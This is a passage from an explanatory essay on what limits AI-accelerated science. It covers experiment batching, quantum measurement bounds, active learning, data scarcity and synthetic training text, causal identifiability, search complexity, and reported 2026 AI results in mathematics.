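| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

If a round takes a month, running 999 tests at a time cuts the project from 20 months to two, but the chemist pays for about 100 times as many tests. So many more are needed because their results overlap. If one concentration works, every higher one will too, so 999 tests have only 1,000 possible patterns of results. Together they yield at most 10 bits, or about a hundredth of a bit per test.

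Other problems allow parallel tests without this waste. To find the one working compound among 1,024, a chemist could number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. For each digit, the chemist would mix all the compounds that have a 1 in that position. The chemist could then test all ten mixtures in a single round, and each result would give one digit of the working compound's number. This method requires that only one compound works and that the others don't interfere with it.

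Comparing treatments also takes few rounds of experiments. Mathematicians study a version of this called the bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. According to *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), someone who makes T choices in about log log T batches can do essentially as well as someone who learns from every result immediately. For a million choices, that is a handful of batches. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that when the aim is to identify the best option with as few samples as possible, smaller differences between options require more rounds. Researchers don't know in advance how small the difference is, so they need early results to decide how large the next batch should be. But the minimum number of rounds grows more slowly than the number of decimal places needed to write the difference.

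Parallel tests also barely help with some problems. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped landscape with sharp creases and many dimensions, where each test reveals the height at one point. It proves that in the worst case, a method with a huge number of tests per round has no better guarantee than one with a single test per round, as long as the number of rounds is small compared with the cube root of the number of dimensions. With r rounds, the remaining error shrinks only as 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

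The proof uses landscapes whose coordinates form an ordered series of blocks. Until a search has solved the first block, the heights it measures contain almost no information about the second, so a million simultaneous tests would all give information about the same block. Debugging software can be like this, because a second fault may stay hidden until someone has fixed the first.

This result applies to the worst case, and Balkanski and Singer mention kinds of problems where parallel tests do help, including landscapes with few dimensions. Most laboratory problems probably lie between the worst case and these easier ones.

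### Quantum limits on measurement

Researchers can make each measurement more precise instead of taking more of them, but quantum mechanics limits the precision. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a detector counts n photons on average, the count typically varies by √n. The relative error is therefore 1/√n, the same scaling as in a clinical trial. More light reduces the error but takes more energy.

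For N independent photons or atoms, physicists call this 1/√N scaling the standard quantum limit. *Advances in Quantum Metrology* (Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone, 2011) explains that entangled particles, whose quantum states are linked, can do better. The best possible scaling is 1/N, called the Heisenberg limit, and *General optimality of the Heisenberg limit for quantum metrology* (Zwierz, 2010) gives a general proof that no measurement strategy beats it. With a million particles, the error could in principle fall from a thousandth to a millionth of the error with one particle.

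Noise from the environment usually brings the scaling back to 1/√N, according to *Achieving the Heisenberg limit in quantum metrology using quantum error correction* (2017), although error correction may preserve the advantage for some kinds of noise.

Gravitational-wave detectors show how much of the advantage survives in practice. They split a laser beam between two long arms and look for changes in the arms' lengths smaller than a proton. GEO 600, a detector in Germany, uses squeezed light, which has smaller fluctuations in the property that matters for the measurement and larger ones in another. Demkowicz-Dobrzański, Banaszek and Schnabel (2013), in *Fundamental quantum interferometry bound for the squeezed-light-enhanced gravitational-wave detector GEO 600*, calculated the smallest possible error when only a share η of the light survives the trip:

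error ≥ √((1 − η) / (ηN))

Ordinary laser light gives an error of √(1/(ηN)), and no quantum technique can reduce this error by a factor of more than 1/√(1 − η). In GEO 600, η was 0.62, so the maximum gain was a factor of 1.6. The detector used about 2 × 10²² photons a second, and without any losses the Heisenberg limit would have allowed a gain of about 100 billion.

*Squeezed states of light and their applications in laser interferometers* (2016) reports that GEO 600's quantum noise was only 8% above the bound, so a better choice of light could hardly reduce it. The bound is a hard limit for a given loss of light, but the loss itself is an engineering constraint. Better mirrors and detectors could reduce the noise further because they would change η. If only 1% of the light were lost, the maximum gain would be 10.

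Physicists also use the name "standard quantum limit" for a trade-off in measuring position. More laser power reduces the counting error, but the photons also push the mirrors about at random. The limit is the lowest combined noise from these two effects when the photons are independent. In *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector below the standard quantum limit*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024) used squeezed light whose properties varied with frequency at LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States with arms 4 km long. Between 35 and 75 hertz, they reduced the quantum noise to as little as 0.7 times the limit. But noise from other sources, such as ground vibration and heat, was about twice as large as the quantum noise at these frequencies. Removing all of the quantum noise would have lowered the total by only about a tenth.

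*Fundamental Limits of Quantum Sensors for Gravitational Wave Detection* (Gaudio, 2026) gives a general formula, similar to Amdahl's law, for how much quantum techniques can improve sensitivity. If β is the share of the noise power they can reduce, the improvement is at most a factor of 1/√(1 − β).

At LIGO, β is around 0.85 above about 200 hertz, and the squeezing achieved so far improves sensitivity there by a factor of 1.6. The detector can therefore observe sources 1.6 times as far away, in about four times the volume of space, so it should detect roughly four times as many events per year at those frequencies. For LISA, a space detector planned for launch in the 2030s, β is only about 0.09. Even perfect quantum sensors would improve its sensitivity by only about 4%, and Gaudio estimates that reducing the main sources of ordinary noise by 10% would improve it at least as much.

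Most fields are much further from quantum limits than LISA is. In a clinical trial, the differences between patients are far larger than any quantum noise in the blood tests.

### Choosing the next experiment

In active learning, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results. The software fits a model to the data, predicts the result of every experiment it could run next, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In Bayesian experimental design, it then picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, an objective that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes as widely used. Laboratories looking for a better material or reaction more often use Bayesian optimisation, which favours experiments likely to beat the best result so far.

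Adesiji and colleagues found a median acceleration factor of 6 for self-driving laboratories, with a range from 1.3 to 100. At the low end, software choosing a single temperature needed 10 trials, while human experts needed 13 or 14. At the high end, software making thin metal films matched the results of 10,000 random experiments with 100 of its own. The gain tends to rise with the number of settings being adjusted, because random choice is less likely to find a good combination when there are more to try. Only 7 of the 33 factors in the review come from new physical experiments, and the rest come from simulations or replays of old data.

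Another of these comparisons set Bayesian optimisation against 50 expert chemists. The task was to maximise the yield of a reaction by choosing from combinations that had already been measured. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, presumably because they knew some chemistry and the software had to learn everything from the results. By the 15th experiment the software was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best combination, which none of the chemists found.

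Active learning's advantage over random choice eventually shrinks. With n random experiments, there is an even chance that at least one falls in the top 0.69/n of all possibilities. So 69 experiments give an even chance of finding something in the top 1%, and a laboratory that can run thousands will probably find a good result whatever order it runs them in. Adesiji and colleagues divided the best result from active learning by the best from the same number of random experiments. This ratio usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then declined. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) reports gains of a typical size, with its two best strategies expected to find values 1.8 and 2 times as high as random choice after 100 experiments.

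If all the options are similar, there is little to gain from choosing well. When the best material is only 20% better than the median one, no algorithm can beat random choice by more than 20%. Several algorithms tested on the toughness of one printed structure produced improvements of only 10 to 20%.

In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number of experiments needed to find a peak grew in proportion to its steepness, and noisy measurements increased that number dramatically for the steepest peaks. Active learning still beat random choice on steep peaks, and by more than on gentle ones. But if a peak is so narrow that nearby results show no sign of it, the software has nothing to learn from and the search becomes unstructured.

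The software also depends on a model, which *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) calls a simulator, to calculate expected information gain. The simulator gives the probability of each result for every possible answer. If it leaves out the true explanation, the software may keep choosing experiments that look informative but aren't. Running a few randomly chosen experiments can catch this with little extra work.

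Even an AI that chose every experiment perfectly would need a minimum number of them. It would need ten yes-or-no tests to be sure of finding the right compound among 1,024, unless it already knew something about the compounds. If existing data ruled out all but 16, four tests would be enough.

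## Running out of existing data

Existing data can make some experiments unnecessary, so a machine that has read everything starts with a large advantage. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects the view, held by some prominent people in AI, that this supply is nearly gone. It quotes Elon Musk's claim that all human data for AI training "has been exhausted", and says that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has declared "peak data".

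People mix up three claims when they talk about running out of data. The first is that AI models have a limited amount of human-written text to learn from. The second is that each science has a limited number of experiments on record. The third is that some questions can't be answered from existing observations, however many there are or however well someone analyses them. Only the third is a hard limit. Money and effort can produce more records, and AI developers have several ways around a shortage of text.

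### The forecast that text would run out

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, a piece of text that averages about 0.8 English words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when developers would have used all public text written by humans. In the 2024 revision, they started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index contains somewhat over 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

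They then adjusted for quality and repetition, since only 10 to 40% of web text seemed good enough to train on, but developers could use the same text several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The largest datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion, and datasets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in just under four years. The forecast's median date for datasets to reach the size of the stock was therefore 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032.

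The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that good datasets needed a large share of books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better, and that models could learn from the same text more than once. The estimated stock grew about thirtyfold, yet the predicted date moved by only four years. New supplies of text also delay the shortage only briefly when demand grows this fast. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding text from private messages and closed social media platforms would delay it by about a year and a half, even if the law and the platforms' owners allowed it.

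Published datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At the forecast rate of 2.4 times a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have become 58 trillion by 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 5 to 22 trillion for a family of open models. Several leading American developers do not disclose their figures, so their datasets may be larger.

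### Learning more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for training grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. With 200 million tokens, repeating the text too often made models worse at predicting new text, because they began to memorise the text they were trained on. A much stronger penalty on large weights (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best recipe. But the gains levelled off as the models grew, so for any given recipe the amount of text still limited how low the error could go.

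Others have since found smaller improvements. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models on copies of the text with random words hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could benefit from 20 passes through the same text instead of 8 if it processed the text in smaller batches. Further changes raised this to 32 passes.

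Smaller batches mean more steps, and each step has to wait for the one before, so getting the best model from limited data can take a long time. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best result. Extra processors can make each step faster, but a developer in a hurry would have to use larger batches and accept a worse model.

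These experiments used at most a few billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek used. If a fivefold gain held at full scale, it would postpone the shortage by about two years at the old rate of growth.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models to find out when this helps. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than on ordinary web pages alone, at least with large datasets. Rephrased pages on their own were no better than ordinary ones, and textbooks written by a model were clearly worse.

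Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to compare ways of rephrasing pages. Turning pages into maths problems or tables worked best. A model with 27 billion parameters was usually no better at rephrasing than one with 1 billion. Most of the gain probably comes from presenting the same content in a form that is easier to learn from, since if it came from information added by the model, the larger one should have helped more.

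*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. They made few factual errors for their size. One of them declined to answer 67% of questions about people and things outside those articles, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web pages. Declining is better than making something up, but it also shows that rewriting 50,000 articles doesn't supply the information in the rest of Wikipedia.

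Training on synthetic text can even lose information. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model writes 10,000 new documents that include it at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A successor trained only on those documents could not recover the fact. Researchers call this gradual loss model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) recommends basing synthetic text on human sources to avoid it. Kang and colleagues studied a single generation of models and found no sign of collapse when training on rephrased pages, but some when training on invented textbooks.

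### Tasks with a checker

Some training needs very little human text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. The program might compare a numerical answer with the known one or run code. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a system that generates such tasks automatically, each with its own checker, so the supply of tasks can grow with computing power.

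The main problem then, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is exploring a huge number of possible responses when few of them earn a reward. If the model never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from. The method also works only for tasks that a program can score, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be scored this way. A shortage of human text therefore looks much less serious for mathematics and programming than it did in 2022, but knowledge that depends on facts about the world still requires someone to collect those facts.

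### The records of a science

Protein structure prediction shows how useful a good archive can be. Since 1971, researchers have deposited the structures they measured in the Protein Data Bank, where specialists check each one and store it in a standard format. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned from roughly 170,000 of these structures and from databases of related protein sequences. It can predict many structures about as accurately as experiments measure them. A prediction takes minutes, but it relies on decades of laboratory work in which measuring a single structure could take months or years.

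AlphaFold is less accurate on structures that are scarce in the archive it was trained on. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, gives the example of the loops that antibodies use to bind their targets. These loops vary a great deal and the archives contain too few of them, so models predict them less accurately. There are also large collections of antibody sequences, but many entries don't record what the antibody binds to or how strongly.

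Few sciences have anything like the Protein Data Bank. Much of what researchers learn goes unpublished, especially when an experiment fails. Suppose chemists have tried one catalyst 100 times and another 1,000 times, and each worked 50 times. If they publish only the successes, the two catalysts look equally good, although the first works ten times as often. No analysis can recover the difference from the published record, because the record doesn't include the number of attempts.

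Ding reports that a model trained on one laboratory's old records, including failed reactions, recommended conditions for making new crystals. These conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those that experienced chemists chose. The result suggests that the failures may have helped, but to measure how much, the researchers would need to compare the model with one trained on the successes alone.

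Missing detail causes similar trouble. If an antibody shows no sign of binding, it may bind weakly, it may have folded badly, or the cells may have produced too little of it. Researchers can't tell which from a record that contains only "no binding". With full records, they can reanalyze old experiments when they have better methods. One group used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records for reactions that nobody had noticed, and confirmed some of them with new experiments.

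Laboratories can also deliberately fill gaps in the data. One project measured the stability of proteins about 776,000 times under consistent conditions, more than four times the number of structures that AlphaFold2 learned from. A stability measurement contains far less information than a structure, but the project shows that an archive need not take fifty years to build. The limits on this work are economic and institutional. Funders could pay for measurements that fill known gaps, and journals could require authors to deposit data from failed experiments.

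### When more observations don't help

Even a complete archive of observations can be insufficient to answer a question. Suppose half of all people have a high level of some protein in their blood. Of these, 80% develop a certain disease, compared with 20% of people with a low level. The protein might cause the disease. Or it might be harmless, and an unknown gene variant, carried by half of all people, might raise both the protein level and the risk of disease.

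| | High protein, disease | High protein, healthy | Low protein, disease | Low protein, healthy | Disease if a drug keeps everyone's protein low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protein causes the disease | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| A gene causes both | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The two explanations predict the same observations. Records from a million more people would make the 40% and 10% estimates more precise but wouldn't favour either explanation. But if 40 people took the drug from an early age, about 8 would fall ill if the protein causes the illness, and about 20 if the gene does. A cutoff of 14 cases would give the wrong answer about 2% of the time.

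Statisticians say the drug's effect is not identifiable from the observations. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) proves that this is normally the case. Unless everyone in the data received a treatment, its effect on the people who didn't receive it is unknown. One can therefore always construct a second model that fits every record but predicts different outcomes for those people under treatment. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a related theorem that, for almost all causal models, observations do not determine the effects of interventions.

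Researchers can sometimes get around this by making assumptions about the causes. If smoking leads to cancer only by way of tar in the lungs, and whatever else makes people smoke has no separate effect on tar, then researchers can calculate smoking's effect on cancer from observations of smoking, tar and cancer alone. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends this method, which matters for questions that would be unethical to test by experiment, such as how stress in pregnancy affects the child. But the assumptions themselves often come from earlier experiments.

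An intervention may also rule out only some explanations. In an example in *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021), intervening on one of two correlated variables rules out three of five possible explanations. If the drug in the example lowered the disease rate to 35%, the protein and a hidden cause might both contribute to the disease.

### Can a model know more than its data?

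A more sweeping argument holds that an AI can never discover anything beyond what its training data contain:

1. The data D give some information about the facts of interest, X.
2. The trained model Z depends only on D and on random numbers that have nothing to do with X.
3. Processing data cannot add information about X.
4. Everything the model writes depends only on Z and on more random numbers.
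5. So neither the model nor anything it writes contains more information about X than D did.
6. So the model cannot produce new knowledge about X.

Step 3 is a theorem, the data processing inequality. It says that if Z depends on X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the same quantity that measures how much an experiment reveals. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which adds up the information in D and Z together in two ways:

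I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The term I(X; Z | D) is the information about X that Z adds for someone who already has D, which is zero by assumption. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D). *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) describes a version for decisions, in which adding noise to an experiment's result never helps the person acting on it.

The protein example is an extreme case. If X is which of the two explanations is true, the observations contain zero bits about X, so by the inequality no AI can extract any from them. The trial with 40 people would supply most of the one bit needed.

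The inequality also explains model collapse. A model trained only on its own output can't gain information about the world, and may lose it. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they repeatedly trained an AI judge on its own verdicts. The judge became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers it was judging stayed the same.

Step 2 fails if training also uses an outside signal S, such as a laboratory result. The limit then rises to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), where the second term is the information about X that S adds to the existing data. Like human scientists, a model that proposes experiments and learns from the results can therefore acquire far more information about X than its original data contained.

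Step 6 fails even without an outside signal, because this definition of information leaves out the work needed to extract it. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so learning them adds zero bits for someone who can calculate instantly. But finding the factors of a thousand-digit number would be a real discovery. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Unlike mutual information, this measure can increase through computation alone.

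Their examples include AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without any human games. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, but nobody has enough computing power to work them all out. AlphaZero played against itself, the rules determined the winner, and training made the winning side's choices more likely. Searching for proofs is similar because the axioms already imply the theorem. A model proposes steps, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them. In both cases, computation makes implicit information explicit, and a reliable checker keeps errors from accumulating.

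For problems without known answers, *CPMobius* (2026) mentions rewarding whichever answer most of the model's attempts agree on, as a substitute for a checker. This can work while the majority is usually right, but a model that makes the same mistake most of the time will learn to make it more often.

The scientific literature also has unnoticed implications. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson saw that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. An AI that has read every paper could propose thousands of such connections, but each would need a trial because no program can check it.

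Using a predictive model to check results is cheaper but risky. BindCraft, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target, uses AlphaFold2 to score its designs. Ding notes that BindCraft's developers also tried screening designs with the newer AlphaFold3, and a substantial proportion of the designs that passed failed in the laboratory.

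## The cost of searching for an answer

Some research needs no physical experiments or further data. A mathematician looking for a proof, or a programmer looking for a security hole, can test each idea on a computer. The difficulty is finding the right idea among an enormous number of possibilities. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) describes much of science as a search through vast numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests.

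### Searching without clues

The query complexity of a problem is the number of tests the best possible method needs to find an answer. Suppose exactly one of N candidates works, and a failed test gives no information about which of the others works. The right candidate is then equally likely to come at any point in the search, so finding it takes about N/2 tests on average. If M candidates work, finding one of them takes about N/(M + 1) tests on average. More intelligence does not reduce these numbers, because there is no information to help choose which candidate to test next.

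A quantum computer can find the right candidate in fewer tests. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm needs about 0.79√N tests for N candidates, and Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that every quantum method needs at least on the order of √N. A quantum computer can apply one test to all the candidates at once, but the weights it gives them in each test must add up to 1. After T tests, at least one candidate has therefore received a total weight of no more than T/N. If that candidate is the right one, the computer's final state differs by at most about 2T/√N from the state it would have reached if no candidate worked. This difference is large enough to detect only when T is at least on the order of √N.

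| Searching a trillion candidates | Tests that run one after another |
|---|---|
| One ordinary computer | 500 billion |
| A million ordinary computers | 500,000 |
| One quantum computer | 785,000 |
| A million quantum computers | 785 |
| One ordinary computer, with the candidates in sorted order | 40 |

A million ordinary computers can finish a search a million times sooner than one, but a million quantum computers running Grover's algorithm finish only a thousand times sooner than one. The algorithm also works only when a calculation can test each possible answer, so it can't replace a laboratory measurement.

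Quantum computers have much larger advantages on some problems with special structure, such as factoring. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) reports that an AI proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The result limits where else such advantages might be found, because it implies that for yes-or-no questions, no quantum method can need drastically fewer queries than the best ordinary one on most inputs.

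The last row of the table shows how much a clue can shorten a search. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10 billion combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 tries are enough. Few real problems have as few clues as the one in the first row, so the effort a search takes depends mostly on how many clues there are and whether the searcher notices them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

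People sometimes cite a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready as proof that no general-purpose method of search can be any good. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are finitely many candidates, and each has one of finitely many possible scores.
2. A method learns about the problem only by testing candidates and seeing their scores.
3. It never tests the same candidate twice.
4. Its performance depends only on the scores it has seen, so calculation between tests is free.
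5. Every possible assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely.
6. So all methods perform equally well on average, including choosing at random.

If four candidates can each be good or bad, there are 16 possible problems. When a test shows that candidate A is good, eight problems remain. Candidate B is good in four of them and bad in the other four, so the test gives no information about B. However many candidates are tested, the results give no information about the untested ones.

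The conclusion follows, and the first four premises fit many real searches fairly well, but the fifth does not. With 1,000 candidates there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible problems, and computer programs shorter than 900 bits can generate fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ of them. Problems with even this much regularity make up less than one in 10³⁰ of the total, and the rest look like noise. Problems in nature have more structure. For example, similar molecules tend to have similar melting points because a few physical laws determine them all.

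Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that a weaker premise is enough, namely that any reshuffling of the scores is as likely as the original. Even this premise is implausible. A chemist who randomly shuffled the melting points of all known molecules would not expect any world to match the new table. Self-driving laboratories also need several times fewer experiments than random choice does, which would be very unlikely if the premise held for their problems.

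The theorem establishes that every advantage in search depends on an assumption about the problem. A method that does well when similar candidates have similar scores must do badly on some other kind of problem. This limitation matters little for a general-purpose AI as long as the problems it does badly on are rare in practice.

### P versus NP

Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems that are easy to solve, and NP is the class whose solutions are easy to check. Checking a Sudoku solution takes seconds, but finding it may take much longer. Whether P and NP are the same has been an open question since 1971, and it was still open on 28 November, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Most computer scientists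 believe that the classes differ.

AI has settled some closely related questions this autumn. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for every method, though perhaps more slowly than 2ⁿ. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with a method whose number of steps grows more slowly than any exponential, and OpenAI announced a refutation at about the same time.

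OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its faster version does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding many products. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The determinant has almost the same formula, with some minus signs, but the number of operations it needs doesn't grow this fast. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97%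 to 95% after the 3-SAT result, then raised it to 96% after this one.

Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle how hard typical scientific problems are. If P equals NP, the fastest method might still take n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n, which is too many to carry out even for n = 10. If P differs from NP, every fast method fails on some inputs, but those may be ones nobody cares about. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is a standard example of a hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

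### Undecidable questions and very long proofs

Some kinds of question are impossible for any program to answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one of them is whether a given program will ever stop. If a program could always predict this, a programmer could use it to write a second program that runs the prediction on itself and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's October results, which extends this to fractions. These results rule out a method that works for every equation, but a researcher usually wants to solve a particular one, and some of these are easy to solve. The paper's example, y² = x³ − 2, has the solution x = 3 and y = 5,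 which anyone can find by trying small numbers.

Undecidability also implies that some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, where f is a formula that a computer can evaluate. A program could then decide whether a statement is provable by checking every text up to that length. No program can decide this for ordinary arithmetic, so no such formula exists. For example, some theorems of n symbols have no proof shorter than 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols.

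Logicians constructed many of the known examples for this purpose, and adding a new axiom can make their proofs short. The theorems that mathematicians care about may be different. In October, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would disturb the pattern of the prime numbers, do not exist. Mathematicians had failed to show this for decades. The proof took eight pages, and two mathematicians soon shortened it to six and then five (凤凰网, *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, 2026).

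Five pages hold about 15,000 characters. At about one bit of information per character, there are around 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. Nobody could have found the proof by blind search, so the model must have had good clues about where to look. The existence of such a proof is weak evidence that P ≠ NP, though Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, thought it was strong evidence. P versus NP concerns how the computation needed to solve the hardest cases of a problem grows with their size, and a single theorem can't show that, even one that people found hard and a machine proved in weeks.

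### Computational irreducibility

Researchers face a different obstacle when they aren't searching for anything and only want to know what a system will do. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour with much less work than simulating every step.

Stephen Wolfram usually illustrates the difficulty of prediction with rows of black and white cells that start with a single black cell and change according to a fixed rule. In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. This produces nested triangles, and a short calculation gives the colour of any cell in the billionth row. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated, but its central column looks random. Wolfram suspects that finding the colour of the billionth cell in that column takes roughly as much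 work as a billion steps of simulation, and in 2019 he offered a prize for a proof.

Theorems in computer science guarantee that some calculations have no large shortcut, but proving this for a particular natural system is usually very difficult. If a system has no such shortcut, a simulation has to work through the steps one after another, so adding computers can't speed it up.

Scientists seldom need to predict every detail of a system. Nobody can track every molecule in a bottle of gas, but the pressure follows a simple law. Engineers can also choose a bridge design whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Irreducibility causes trouble mainly when the detail itself matters, as in a long-range weather forecast.

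### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, a machine can propose an idea, test it and check the result entirely by computation. So if heavy automation removes the main limit on discovery in any field, it should do so in mathematics first.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. An average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000. Almost every result came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had used as many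 as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a prediction from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion. Leaving out smaller factors, the Riemann hypothesis says that a standard estimate of this count is off by no more than about a million. The October result allows an error of about 32 billion. It was still a major advance, because the permitted error grows as the 7/8th power of the upper limit (here, a trillion), and nobody had previously proved a bound with any fixed power below 1. OpenAI said this result did not come from its usual procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

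The full proof came only 45 days later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Four days after that, OpenAI settled how the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. Using AI, OpenAI had found a record-breaking method with this exponent in October, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower one.

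On December 1, Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

The degree–diameter problem asks how large a network can be if each point has at most d connections and any two points are at most k steps apart. With d = 3 and k = 2, the largest possible network has 10 points, which are any starting point, its three neighbours and the six points two steps away. Nobody knows the answer for most larger values of d and k, and a public table lists the largest network found so far for 126 combinations.

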